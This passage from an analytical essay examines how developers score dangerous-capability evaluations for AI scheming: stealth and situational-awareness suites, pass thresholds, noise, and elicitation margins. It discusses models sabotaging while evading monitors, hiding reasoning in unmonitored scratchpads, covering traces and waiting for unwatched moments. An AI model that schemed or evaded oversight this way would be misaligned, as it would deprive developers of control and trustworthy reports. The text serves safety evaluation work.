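A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail a 25% bar but almost certainly pass the at-least-once rule with 50 or 75 attempts. With 75 attempts, a model that succeeds roughly 1% of the time is about as likely to pass the rule as to fail it. With ten attempts, that rate is almost 7%. Changing the number of attempts therefore changes the effective pass bar.

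Google has changed the number of attempts per challenge several times. It ran between 10 and 30 for its Gemini 2.0 models, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It says the increase gives a better signal on difficult tasks with a low chance of success. It accepts that this prevents a strict comparison between models, but gives priority to measuring the newest ones accurately because the older ones are further from the critical levels. That is a sensible priority for a safety decision, but some of the apparent progress between models may come from the extra attempts.

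Recording the number of successes largely solves this problem. If a model succeeds in two of 75 attempts, a random selection of ten of those attempts would include at least one success with probability 1 − (65 × 64)/(75 × 74), or 25%. The developer can compare that figure with the results of an older model that had only ten attempts, but couldn't calculate it if they had recorded only that the newer model solved the challenge.

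Another option is to use the best score from a fixed number of attempts. On RE-Bench, Google allows sixteen two-hour attempts per task. It draws repeated samples of sixteen from 24 completed runs and takes the highest score in each sample. For one task it uses the average instead, because the agent can't see its scores there and so couldn't pick out its best result. Similarly, a model's best attempt is a fair measure of stealth only if the model could discard the bad ones, and it can't take back an attempt that has alerted a monitor.

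An average also shows whether a model is consistent, which the at-least-once rule ignores. Google seems to have given consistency some weight with a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains in machine-learning research and misalignment, along with some impressive results, but considered the model too inconsistent.

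### One success or no detection

The choice between a success rate and the at-least-once rule should depend on what happens to a scheming model when an attempt fails. A model that plants flaws in software may get to try many times, because a reviewer who catches one flaw will probably take it for an ordinary bug. Such a model needs only one undetected success, so even a tiny success rate matters. If its chance of success is 0.3% per try and it has 1,000 opportunities in deployment, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

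Such a model would fail all fifty test attempts 86% of the time. Testers would need nearly 1,300 straight failures to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval down to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers usually have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method achieves this through black-box testing alone, where testers see only what the system does. By the same formula, showing a probability that low would take almost four billion straight failures by the model. Testers using an at-least-once rule can therefore detect that a model is capable of an isolated success, but if they see no successes, they can't rule one out for a model that will have thousands of chances.

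Other schemes end when someone notices them, because a developer that catches one copy of a model acting covertly can shut down every copy. Testers therefore need to separate failures that raise suspicion from failures that nobody would notice. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds undetected and *d* the chance that it leads to detection. If the model keeps trying until one of these happens, the probability that it succeeds before being detected is *s* / (*s* + *d*).

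A scoring rule that records only passes and failures can give the same score to two models when one is far more dangerous. For example, two models might both succeed on 5% of attempts, which gives each a 98% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 75 attempts. If the first is caught on 45% of attempts, it has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If the second is caught on only 1%, that chance is 83%.

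A long campaign requires even more reliability. If a model has to carry out twenty covert actions undetected, and each goes unnoticed 80% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of completing the campaign. That chance is 36% if each action goes unnoticed 95% of the time, and 82% at 99%. A challenge that tests one such action would need a pass threshold well above 25% to represent this threat, and solving it once in fifty attempts would be almost irrelevant.

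The calculation assumes that detections are independent, which is doubtful because a monitor that misses one action may miss all similar ones. A longer challenge would test the campaign directly, but the same budget would cover fewer attempts.

The right rule depends on the threat. The at-least-once rule suits threats where a single success causes the harm and failed attempts have no consequences. When the harm depends on staying hidden, it makes more sense to require a high success rate and record detections. Google's stealth suite tests for harm that depends on staying hidden, so comparing the model's normal performance with that of people makes more sense there than borrowing the rule for cyber challenges, which Google uses to estimate how much a model could help an attacker who can keep trying.

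### Spurious failures

A failed attempt is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. An attempt can instead fail because the test environment crashes, a tool returns an error, or the model refuses a devious objective. Refusals are a particular problem in stealth tests because testers ask for behaviour that developers train models to avoid. Deliberate failure can look the same in the results, but it requires different checks.

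The model with 12 successes in 50 attempts missed the 25% bar. But if a broken tool caused ten of its failures, it succeeded on 12 of 40 valid attempts, or 30%, and passed. Rerunning the broken attempts is better than dropping them, because faults may be more common when the model tries something ambitious. Refusals also lower the success rate. If a model refuses 20 of 50 attempts and succeeds on 12, its success rate on the attempts it didn't refuse is 40%, which is closer to what a capability test should measure.

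Such faults affect success rates and at-least-once rules differently. If a fifth of attempts break at random, a 5% success rate falls to 4%, but the model's chance of solving the challenge at least once in 75 attempts falls only from 98% to 95%. Neither rule works if a fault affects every attempt. To catch such a fault, testers should check that a person or a scripted solution can complete the challenge before they run any model on it.

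Google tries to prevent some spurious failures and looks for others afterwards. When Gemini 3 Pro produced an invalid command, the software around it returned the error and allowed up to five tries before the step failed. Google then sampled transcripts in each risk area and checked them by hand and with Gemini's help. The automated checks on agentic tests covered 12 failure modes, including hallucinations, problems calling tools and error messages from the environment. Sampling can miss an intermittent fault, though. If a fault affects 10% of attempts, a random sample of ten transcripts will miss it 35% of the time.

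Transcripts can also show that a model misunderstood what the testers wanted. In one situational-awareness challenge, a tool that Gemini 3 Pro had to use gave wrong answers. The model considered whether to fix the tool or follow it, and reasoned that agents in environments like this are usually supposed to accept odd results, in case a later check depends on them. If an attempt fails for that reason, the model noticed the fault but guessed wrong about the rules. The Frontier Model Forum recommends running tests several times with varied prompts, which can show whether a low score depends on the wording of the task.

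Reading transcripts can also uncover false passes. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of twelve hard cyber challenges, but it found unintended shortcuts on two of the eleven. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended, so Google counted both. Without those two, the score would have been nine. An at-least-once rule is especially prone to this error, because one lucky shortcut in 75 attempts is enough to pass.

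Google DeepMind sometimes assumes a model would pass a challenge without running it. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it left out one stealth challenge that earlier models had solved and assumed the new model could solve it too. It reported one pass out of four, although this assumption implied two out of five. Assuming success is cautious, but newer models don't always match their predecessors' scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on one of the four stealth challenges that Google ran.

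## Deciding how many passes raise an alert

Once each challenge has a pass or a fail, the developer has to decide whether the results together should raise an alert. The simplest way is to choose a fraction *f* of the suite in advance and raise an alert when a model passes at least that fraction. In a suite of *n* challenges, the number of passes needed is *f* × *n*, rounded up. If *f* is one half, that means six passes out of eleven, three out of five or two out of four.

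Anyone can check a count of passes, and it is hard to reinterpret once the results are in. But using a count assumes that every challenge is equally informative and provides independent evidence, and neither assumption fits the stealth and situational-awareness suites well.

Google DeepMind does not state the fraction it uses in its model cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Barrett and colleagues do not give one either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on almost every attempt at three situational-awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the rest and stayed below the alert threshold. If Google DeepMind applies a plain count to that suite, a model must pass more than three of the eleven challenges, or more than 27%, to raise an alert.

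Google DeepMind has offered little justification for its thresholds and, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, described them as "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers' worry that the situational-awareness pass rate is too low is no stronger for a whole suite than for a single challenge, since a low value raises the alert too early rather than too late. The lack of an explanation for the number is a more serious problem. Explaining it would require an estimate of how many challenges a model at the target level would pass. For situational awareness, testers could make this estimate by putting the missing facts about the deployment into a model's instructions and seeing how many more challenges it passed.

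### Small suites move in large steps

One pass moves the score by 9 percentage points in an eleven-challenge suite, by 20 in a five-challenge suite and by 25 in a four-challenge suite. Because the number of passes must be a whole number, the fraction a developer announces as its alert threshold can differ a lot from the one that takes effect.

| Announced fraction | Four challenges | Five challenges | Eleven challenges |
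|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 passes (50%) | 2 passes (40%) | 4 passes (36%) |
| 50% | 2 passes (50%) | 3 passes (60%) | 6 passes (55%) |
| 60% | 3 passes (75%) | 3 passes (60%) | 7 passes (64%) |

With four stealth challenges, thresholds of 30% and 50% are the same rule, because both require two passes. Having so few challenges also leaves little room for an earlier warning, since a model with one pass is already as close to the alert as it can get without triggering it.

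Removing a challenge from the evaluation can change whether the same model raises an alert. Suppose a model passes two of five challenges, or 40%, and the alert threshold is 50%. If the developer drops a challenge the model failed, the score rises to two of four, which raises the alert. If the developer drops one the model passed, the score falls to 25%.

This problem has come up in practice. Google DeepMind reported a stealth score of one out of four for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which becomes two out of five if it includes a fifth challenge that the company assumed the model would pass. Only the second score would trigger an alert set at 40%. A later model that also scores one out of four matches Deep Think's result only if it took the same four challenges and would also pass the fifth.

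Developers have good reasons to retire challenges. Google, for example, dropped its older cyber evaluations because they added little to what its main benchmark already showed. But if a developer removes a challenge that every model passes and keeps the same percentage threshold, the alert becomes harder to trigger. In a five-challenge suite with a 60% threshold, a model that always passes one challenge needs to pass two of the other four to raise an alert. Once the easy challenge is removed, the model needs to pass three of those four, because 60% of four is 2.4, which rounds up to three. To keep the alert where it was, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 50%.

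Changing a challenge also makes scores harder to compare. Google DeepMind made a few of its cyber challenges more realistic, which lowered the scores of older models. It also warned that Gemini 2.0 Pro's results were not directly comparable because that model's evaluation omitted five challenges. The safest comparison between two models uses only the challenges that both took in the same form and lists any assumed passes separately.

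### How noise changes the count

Each pass in the count is uncertain. With fifty attempts and a 25% pass bar, a model needs 13 successes to pass. A model with a true success rate of 30% is above the bar, but it will still fail about 22% of the time.

Suppose a model truly clears the bar on 8 of 11 challenges, and each of the eight registers as a pass with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The remaining three never register. The chance of at least *k* passes is then the sum, over every *j* from *k* to 8, of

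C(8, *j*) × 0.8^*j* × 0.2^(8 − *j*),

where C(8, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* challenges out of eight. On average the model gets 6.4 passes. The table shows how often it sets off an alert, along with models that truly clear fewer challenges.

| Alert set at | Truly clears 5 | Truly clears 6 | Truly clears 7 | Truly clears 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passes | 33% | 66% | 85% | 94% |
| 6 passes | 0% | 26% | 58% | 80% |
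| 7 passes | 0% | 0% | 21% | 50% |
| 8 passes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

If eight challenges represent the target level, an alert set at eight passes misses a model at that level five times out of six. An alert at six catches it 80% of the time. To catch it at least 90% of the time, a developer has to lower the threshold to five, but that alert also goes off 66% of the time for a model whose true level is six. Whether that is a false alarm depends on how soon the model's successors could reach eight.

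Lucky passes matter less when an alert requires five passes than when it requires one or two. If a model can't truly pass any of eleven challenges but has a 5% chance of a lucky pass on each, it gets at least one pass in 43% of rounds, but five or more in only about one round in 9,000.

A developer should allow for this noise only once, either by lowering the count from eight to six or five, or by judging each challenge by the upper end of its confidence interval. With the second method, a true success rate of 30% counts as a pass more than 99% of the time, so an alert at eight passes would catch the model in the example 98% of the time, though with more false alarms. Doing both would make the alert much more sensitive than the developer intended.

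A count also doesn't show which challenges a model passed. Gemini 3 Pro solved three situational-awareness challenges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three that no other model had solved consistently. If "solved" means the same thing in both reports, the two models together solved six of eleven, but a count of three for each would suggest no progress. A cautious developer could count every challenge that any of its recent models has passed, reasoning that a closely related model probably has the ability even if it failed the challenge.

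### Passing and failing together

The calculation above assumes that the results of different challenges are independent, which is unlikely when all the challenges use the same scaffold and similar prompts. If the prompt doesn't suit the model, the model may fail many challenges at once.

At the extreme, all eight challenges register together with probability 0.8, and otherwise none do. The alert then goes off 80% of the time whether the developer sets it at one pass or at eight. For a milder case, suppose the set-up suits the model in half of the test rounds, and each challenge in those rounds registers with probability 0.95. In the other half the probability is 0.65, so the average is still 0.8.

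| Alert set at | Independent | Partly linked | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 passes | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| 7 passes | 50% | 56% | 80% |
| 8 passes | 17% | 35% | 80% |

When results are linked, very high and very low pass counts become more likely. This helps an alert threshold that is set very high, because a model having a good round tends to do better on all the challenges, but it weakens the protection a lower threshold is meant to provide. In the partly linked case, lowering the threshold from eight passes to six raises the chance of an alert by 36 percentage points rather than 63. Repeating the test with the same prompt and scaffold would not help much either, because a set-up that fails once will probably fail again. Varying the set-up between rounds or challenges makes it less likely that they all fail together.

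There is a standard way to express how much information linked challenges lose. If every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* results is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.27, eleven challenges are worth about three. With 0.5, they are worth fewer than two. Adding more challenges of the same kind barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 3.7 for a correlation of 0.27.

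### Do the suites contain enough separate tests?

Barrett and colleagues also concluded that the situational-awareness suite contains about three distinct tests, though they grouped similar challenges rather than measuring correlations. They counted the nine challenges that depend on the same realisation as one test and the other two as one each. If passing half the challenges raises the alert, the nine similar ones can raise it by themselves. A model that passed only the other two would score 18% and raise no alert, even though by this grouping it had passed two of the three distinct tests.

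The similarity could also reduce how much warning an alert gives. If the one realisation let a new model pass all nine challenges, its number of passes would jump from at most two to at least nine. Any alert threshold from three to nine would be reached at the same time, so lowering the threshold within that range would give no earlier warning.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro results partly address this concern. At most two of the three challenges it mastered can lie outside the group of nine, so it solved at least one challenge in the group almost every time. It was inconsistent on at least six others in the group. The nine therefore differ at least in difficulty and are not one test repeated nine times. Using similar challenges of varying difficulty is a sensible way to see how close a model is to mastering a skill.

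That answers the objection about independence better than the one about coverage. Google DeepMind says situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking new information. The reviewers object that Google DeepMind never argues in the safety case that the suite covers all three. Google DeepMind could answer that a single challenge may require all of them, since the model has to look for a fact about its set-up, understand it and act on it. A pass would then be good evidence of all three, but a failure would show only that the model lacked something it needed in this kind of environment, where it works as an agent on a computer system with access to its own settings. Barrett and colleagues want the suite extended to awareness that comes from prompts, stored memory and work over several sessions.

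They criticize what the stealth challenges measure as well as how much they overlap. The two challenges they find most informative involve covering up traces and getting content past a classifier. They argue that two others are weak evidence against the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth, and that at least one of the two measures persuasion more than stealth. A persuasive model that is poor at hiding might pass both, so an alert set at two passes out of five could go off without any sign of stealth ability.

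Overlapping challenges can be useful, because several tests of the same skill make the estimate of that skill steadier, and a real cover-up would require several related skills at once. But the developer shouldn't count five overlapping challenges as five independent pieces of evidence. Dropping the three weaker ones wouldn't solve the problem, because a suite of two can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The developer needs additional challenges of different kinds, which take more work to build than variations on existing ones.

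### Joining the two suites

An "and" rule raises the alert only when a model crosses the thresholds of both suites. This is the closest match to Google's single joint capability level for stealth and situational awareness. An "or" rule raises the alert when a model crosses either threshold, which fits the reviewers' advice to treat a model as safe only if it lacks both abilities. Google DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro fits either rule, because the company judged that the model fell short on situational awareness and was similar to its predecessor in stealth.

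The two rules can differ greatly in how much warning they give. Suppose a developer tests its newest model every January, April, July and October. Its models cross the situational-awareness threshold in time for the January test, cross the stealth threshold in November, and reach the target level for both in December. The "or" rule raises the alert in January, eleven months before the models reach the target level. The "and" rule doesn't raise it until the following January, a month after they reach it.

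But the "or" rule also raises more false alarms. The next table compares a model that truly clears 8 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 3 of 4 stealth challenges with one that clears the same 8 but only 1 stealth challenge. Each cleared challenge again registers independently with probability 0.8.

| Alert rule | Model with both abilities | Model with situational awareness only |
|---|---|---|
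| 6 of 11 and 3 of 4 | 41% | 0% |
| 6 of 11 and 2 of 4 | 71% | 0% |
| 6 of 11 or 3 of 4 | 90% | 80% |

The "and" rule misses most models with both abilities when the stealth alert needs three passes, because a model that can pass exactly three tests won't trigger the alert if it fails one of them by chance. Requiring only two stealth passes greatly reduces these misses. The difference between the rules narrows if both suites use the same scaffold, since a poor scaffold can hide both abilities.

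The "or" rule raises an alert even when a model has only one of the two abilities. It is the better choice when stealth is close behind situational awareness, because the model could soon have both. It mostly creates extra work when stealth is far behind and improving slowly.

That balance will change once every new model passes the situational-awareness suite. The "or" rule will then raise an alert every time, so its alerts will no longer be informative. The "and" rule will depend entirely on the stealth suite, and so on four or five overlapping challenges. A developer could prepare by using "or" at first to trigger extra stealth testing, and by building a larger stealth suite before situational awareness becomes routine.

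### Alternatives to a plain count

In some risk areas, Google relies on methods other than counting passes, each of which addresses one weakness of counting but introduces another. For AI research it averages scores across tasks, for manipulation it measures how far the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it relies on expert judgement.

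Weighting the challenges is the smallest change. A plain count can mislead when a suite mixes easy and hard challenges. On one of its cyber suites, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Its overall pass rate was 87%, although it failed most of the challenges closest to real attacks. Google later addressed this by concentrating on the 12 hardest challenges in another set of 50, which amounts to giving the other 38 a weight of zero.

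Less drastic weights can still reverse a ranking. Suppose four stealth challenges have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, with harder challenges weighted more. A model that passes only the hardest challenge gets 50%, and a model that passes only the two easiest gets 25%. A plain count of passes would rank the second model higher.

But a challenge may be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The customer-support challenge requires planning over many steps, so weighting it heavily for difficulty could make a stealth score measure planning instead. Weighting by relevance to the threat is more defensible, though it relies more on opinion. Giving equal weight to each distinct ability would correct for the nine similar situational-awareness challenges, but the result on each of the other two would then change the score by 33 points. A developer should fix its weights before seeing the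 results.

A more ambitious approach estimates one ability score from all the challenges. Item response theory, a method that examiners use for school and aptitude tests, gives each challenge a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ* on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a pass is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the challenge separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. When *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time.

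This largely solves the problem of missing challenges. A model with an ability of 1 that attempts four challenges with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 should pass 2.4 of them on average, or 60%. Without the easiest challenge, it should pass 1.5 of 3, or 50%. The fraction falls but the ability is still 1, so a developer could set the alert at a fixed ability and add or retire challenges without changing that threshold.

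Even with this method, a small suite gives an imprecise estimate of ability. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(Σ*a*²*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of passing each challenge. For the four challenges it is about 1.16, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −1.3 to 3.3. Across that interval, the chance of passing a challenge of difficulty 1 ranges from 9% to 91%. Even eleven challenges matched perfectly to the model's ability would leave a range of 23% to 77%. Using all fifty attempts on each challenge would give precise success rates for those tasks, but it wouldn't test stealth on any others.

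The developer also needs results from many varied models to estimate the difficulties, and a few closely related Gemini versions would give poor estimates. The standard statistical model assumes that passes are independent once we know a model's ability. The situational-awareness challenges are similar to each other, so they probably violate that assumption, which would make the calculated interval too narrow.

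An average needs no such model. On RE-Bench, a public benchmark Google uses to test AI research skills, a score of 1 represents the human reference solution. Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and still placed it below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be higher than the human reference. A likely reason is that RE-Bench tasks require less context than most real research, which makes them easier for a model. An average changes in small steps and reflects partial progress, but one outstanding result can make up for several poor ones. Scores of 3.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 average 1.24, although the model beat the reference only once. That would be misleading for stealth, because being very persuasive doesn't erase the traces a model leaves in a log.

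The opposite approach is to rely on a single decisive challenge that realistically tests the whole threat. Of the existing stealth challenges, the one about covering up traces is the best candidate. Barrett and colleagues consider it especially valuable because it combines several of the skills a real cover-up would need. The result would be easy to interpret, but a bug or an unintended shortcut in that one environment could decide it. The alert would also tend to come late, because a model would pass such a realistic challenge when it reaches the target level, not a few months before.

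A decisive challenge works better alongside a count of passes. Suppose a model triggers an alert by passing at least six of eleven challenges or by passing a separate decisive one. If each criterion alone would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the two results are independent, using both raises the chance of catching it to 96%. Using both also increases false alarms, so the developer needs to be confident that only a dangerous model would pass the decisive challenge.

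Expert judgement can use evidence that scores discard, such as whether a model failed at the first step or the last. Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks mainly because of experts' findings and the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model on specific scenarios, then estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with its help. They disagreed, however, about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

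Expert judgement is harder to trust for stealth than for weapons or hacking. Experts in those fields can draw on known cases and established training, but few people have professional experience of a model hiding its actions from its developer. Relying on judgement also makes it easier for staff who want to release a model to discount a worrying result, which a count is meant to prevent. A developer can limit that danger by letting experts raise an alert that the count missed but not cancel one that it raised. The experts would also have to explain in writing why they thought the model was still below the target level.

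## Leaving a margin for ability the test did not bring out

A model will score below what it can do if testers word the prompt badly, leave out a useful tool or stop a run too early. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a test brought out and the ability that better prompting, tools or training could bring out. In the invented suite of ten challenges, the developer guessed that closing this gap would let the model pass one more challenge. Testers can replace the guess with an estimate by changing one part of the set-up at a time and measuring how much the success rate changes.

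### Sources of the gap

Prompts are the easiest part of the test to vary. Testers can write ten versions of the instructions and keep the one that scores highest, but that score will be partly luck. If all ten versions had a true success rate of 10% and each were tried fifty times, the highest observed rate would still average about 17%. Testers should therefore rerun the winning prompt and count only the new attempts.

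In a stealth challenge, the prompt also affects how cautious the model is. Suppose a bold prompt leads the model to finish its hidden task on 60% of attempts but escape notice on only 15% of those, for an overall success rate of 9%. A timid prompt might give 20% and 90%, or 18% overall, and a prompt in between might give 45% and 60%, or 27% overall. The model would exceed a 25% threshold only with the in-between prompt.

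Anthropic (2025) says in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it is not highly confident in its elicitation of Claude Opus 4 on SHADE-Arena. This test gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task. The model succeeds if it completes the side task while a monitor model rates its suspiciousness below 30 out of 100. Anthropic found it hard to tune the balance between effective and subtle sabotage, and says more work on prompts could plausibly improve the scores noticeably.

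The scores also depended on where the model could reason before acting.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking on, and monitored | 11% | 0% |
| Extended thinking off, with a private scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| Neither | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 scored 0% in the first condition because it kept mentioning the side task in its monitored thinking, despite instructions not to. The private scratchpad raised its score from 17% to 26%, although Anthropic notes that a fully hidden scratchpad makes the task artificially easy.

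Scaffolding can matter as much as the prompt. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested models on computer-use tasks of increasing difficulty, first alone and then with a scaffold that plans, reasons about its tools and checks each step. It reports that the scaffold roughly doubled the success of two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest tasks. A scaffold with simpler self-checks gave similar gains. On the hardest tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold had only modest success.

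*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the software around coding agents, hypothesizes that a few basic elements, such as a command line and a file of notes, raise success steeply and that further additions add little. Google's stealth and situational-awareness tests already use a scaffold that prompts the model to reason and reflect. If the hypothesis is right, the scores probably include most of what scaffolding can add, at least for the model and tasks tested.

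Testers can easily measure the effect of tools by running the same model with and without them and changing nothing else. For Gemini 3 Pro's cyber tests, Google added web search, a reader for long files and Python on Windows, but it also changed the number of attempts and allowed more steps, so the scores don't show what the tools contributed.

Gains from inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works, show less sign of levelling off. Testers usually limit this compute by capping tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when given ten million tokens or more. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In another AISI study, which tested seven models on two simulated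 multi-step cyber-attacks, going from ten million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. Performance kept rising by a similar amount each time the budget grew by the same factor. A team that stops at ten million tokens may therefore measure performance well below the model's limit.

The number of attempts contributes to the gap mainly under an at-least-once rule. A developer using that rule should base the number of attempts on how many chances the model would get in deployment.

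Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can reduce refusals and give the model practice at the kind of task in the test. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers keeping "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing only. The benefit of practice is less certain. Anthropic tried small-scale fine-tuning on SHADE-Arena without success, and similar light training had produced no practically significant improvement in slightly earlier models. This is some evidence against a large gap between measured and actual ability, but it doesn't show what a serious training effort would achieve.

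Testers can't add up the gains from different improvements, because the gains overlap. For example, a prompt that asks for a plan may add little to a scaffold that already makes one. To measure the overlap, testers can run a challenge with neither improvement, with each one alone, and with both.

### Turning a gain into a margin

Once testers have measured a gain on some challenges, they need a way to apply it to others with different success rates. Adding percentage points or multiplying rates can give success rates above 100%. Expressing the gain as a change in odds avoids this problem. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds.

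If better scaffolding lifts a model's success rate on one challenge from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and the log-odds rise by ln 2.25, or 0.81. On a challenge where the model started at 30%, the same factor would raise the odds from 0.429 to 0.964, a success rate of 49%.

| Measured rate | Add 10 points | Double the rate | Add 0.81 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
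| 1% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 60% | 49% |
| 60% | 70% | 120% | 77% |
| 95% | 105% | 190% | 98% |

Item response theory gives a reason to expect gains to behave this way. In the formula from the previous section, the log-odds of success are *a*(*θ* − *b*), so raising ability *θ* by a fixed amount increases the log-odds equally on every challenge with the same *a*.

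Evaluators can also use log-odds to check whether two improvements overlap. Suppose a scaffold alone lifts success from 10% to 20% and a larger token budget alone lifts it from 10% to 18%. The log-odds shifts are 0.81 and 0.68. If the improvements work independently, the shifts add up to 1.49, and the model should reach 33% with both. If it reaches only 24%, the combined shift is 1.04, which means the improvements partly overlap.

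The conversion needs both the starting and the finishing rate, which headline figures often omit. From a starting rate of 40%, a "25% gain" could mean a rise to 50% (a shift of 0.41) or to 65% (a shift of 1.02).

A developer can apply the shift by lowering the pass bar. Dividing the odds for a 25% bar by 2.25 lowers the bar to 12.9%, so a model reaches it with seven successes in fifty attempts rather than thirteen. If the developer also requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the bar, a model is cleared only if it succeeds at most once.

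The number of passes a shift adds depends on how many challenges are just below the bar. Suppose a model passes three of eleven challenges and has success rates between 13% and 25% on another three. A shift of 0.81 doubles its count to six. If it had instead scored below 12% on every challenge it failed, the same shift would add no passes. Subtracting a fixed number of passes from the alert threshold would be too little in the first case and too much in the second. It is better to shift the success rate on each challenge and recount the passes, without also lowering the threshold for the same gap.

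The score already includes gains that testers have found and used, so the margin has to cover improvements they couldn't apply to every challenge and those they haven't found. Testers can estimate the undiscovered part by tracking how quickly the gains shrink. If three equal rounds of work on prompts and scaffolds add 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 in log-odds, and each further round would add half as much as the one before, the remaining gain is about 0.2, which would lift a 20% success rate to 23%. The extrapolation fails if someone invents a new technique, so a second team that hasn't seen the first team's methods is a useful check.

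Google hasn't explained how it makes this allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gives the company 25% for describing how its capability assessments account for improvements made after training. It suggests that Google's "safety buffer" probably covers them. But the passage it quotes from Google's framework links the buffer to the rate of progress, so Google may have meant the buffer only as the allowance for newer models.

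### When a shift does not carry over

A rate of zero has no finite log-odds, so testers cannot calculate a shift from it or apply one to it. If a missing tool made success impossible, adding the tool could raise the rate from 0% to 60%. Testers can start from the upper end of the confidence interval, which is about 7% after fifty failures, but that still assumes the model had a fair chance to succeed.

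An average can also hide uneven gains across challenges. Suppose a model always solves one of ten challenges and never solves the other nine. A new tool lets it solve one more every time. The average rises from 10% to 20%, which looks like a shift of 0.81 in log-odds, but the tool did nothing for the remaining eight challenges. Testers should compare gains challenge by challenge before assuming that the same shift applies to all of them.

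AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models made better use of larger token budgets than older ones. A developer that measured the benefit of extra tokens on last year's model would therefore probably leave too small a margin for this year's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, earlier assessments may be a reasonable guide when a new model is an incremental improvement, but new experiments are needed after a large jump in capability.

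Applying a shift from other agentic tasks to stealth is especially risky, because changes that improve ordinary performance can make a model easier to catch. Extra steps help a coding agent find and fix its errors, but they may also give a monitor more to notice. Extended thinking usually helps on hard tasks, yet in SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 did worst with extended thinking on because the monitor could read its reasoning.

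Situational-awareness challenges have a different weakness. Nine of the eleven require the same realisation, so a prompt that hinted at it could raise all nine scores together. The hint would also give away part of what the test is meant to measure, so the gain is relevant only if the model would get similar information in deployment.

### Misuse and scheming need different margins

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines capability elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with as much prompting, fine-tuning and inference compute as a motivated bad actor would use. Shah and colleagues admit that elicitation has no clear stopping point, because a model's performance can always be improved further. They think that outdoing every likely attacker would probably be too conservative, and they leave the right amount of effort as an open question.

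That definition suits misuse, where the developer's testers compete with everyone who can access the model. Outsiders may outnumber the testers, have more time and know their field better. They also keep improving their methods after the tests end. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to leave room for better techniques, treat results as valid for a limited time, or both.

A scheming model doesn't need an outsider to draw out its abilities, so the margin depends on what the model can do in the developer's own deployment, with the tools, permissions and context it has there. In one respect this makes the margin easier to set, because the developer controls the deployment and can study it directly, rather than having to guess how a criminal group would retrain the model.

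The gap between the ability a test brings out and the ability of the deployed agent may be large, since a product team may have spent months improving the company's coding agent while the safety testers used a simpler scaffold. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the deployed agent instead of mainly the base model. They also describe how one copy of a model can store its findings in logs or memory for later copies to read.

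To measure this part of the gap, a developer could run the same challenges in a sealed copy of its deployment, with the real agent software and a memory filled by weeks of ordinary work. If success rises from 10% in the standard test to 20% in the copy, the shift of 0.81 in log-odds directly estimates what the standard test missed. Anthropic's scratchpad results suggest also checking whether agents can write anywhere that isn't monitored. If they can, Opus 4's 26% may be closer to its ability in deployment than the 0% it scored when its thinking was monitored.

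Even a test that copies deployment perfectly does not let the model choose when to act. Suppose a model can act undetected 5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 80% of the time on one occasion in a hundred. Testers who sample occasions at random will record a success rate of about 6%, but if the model can recognise the good occasion and wait for it, its chance of success is 80%.

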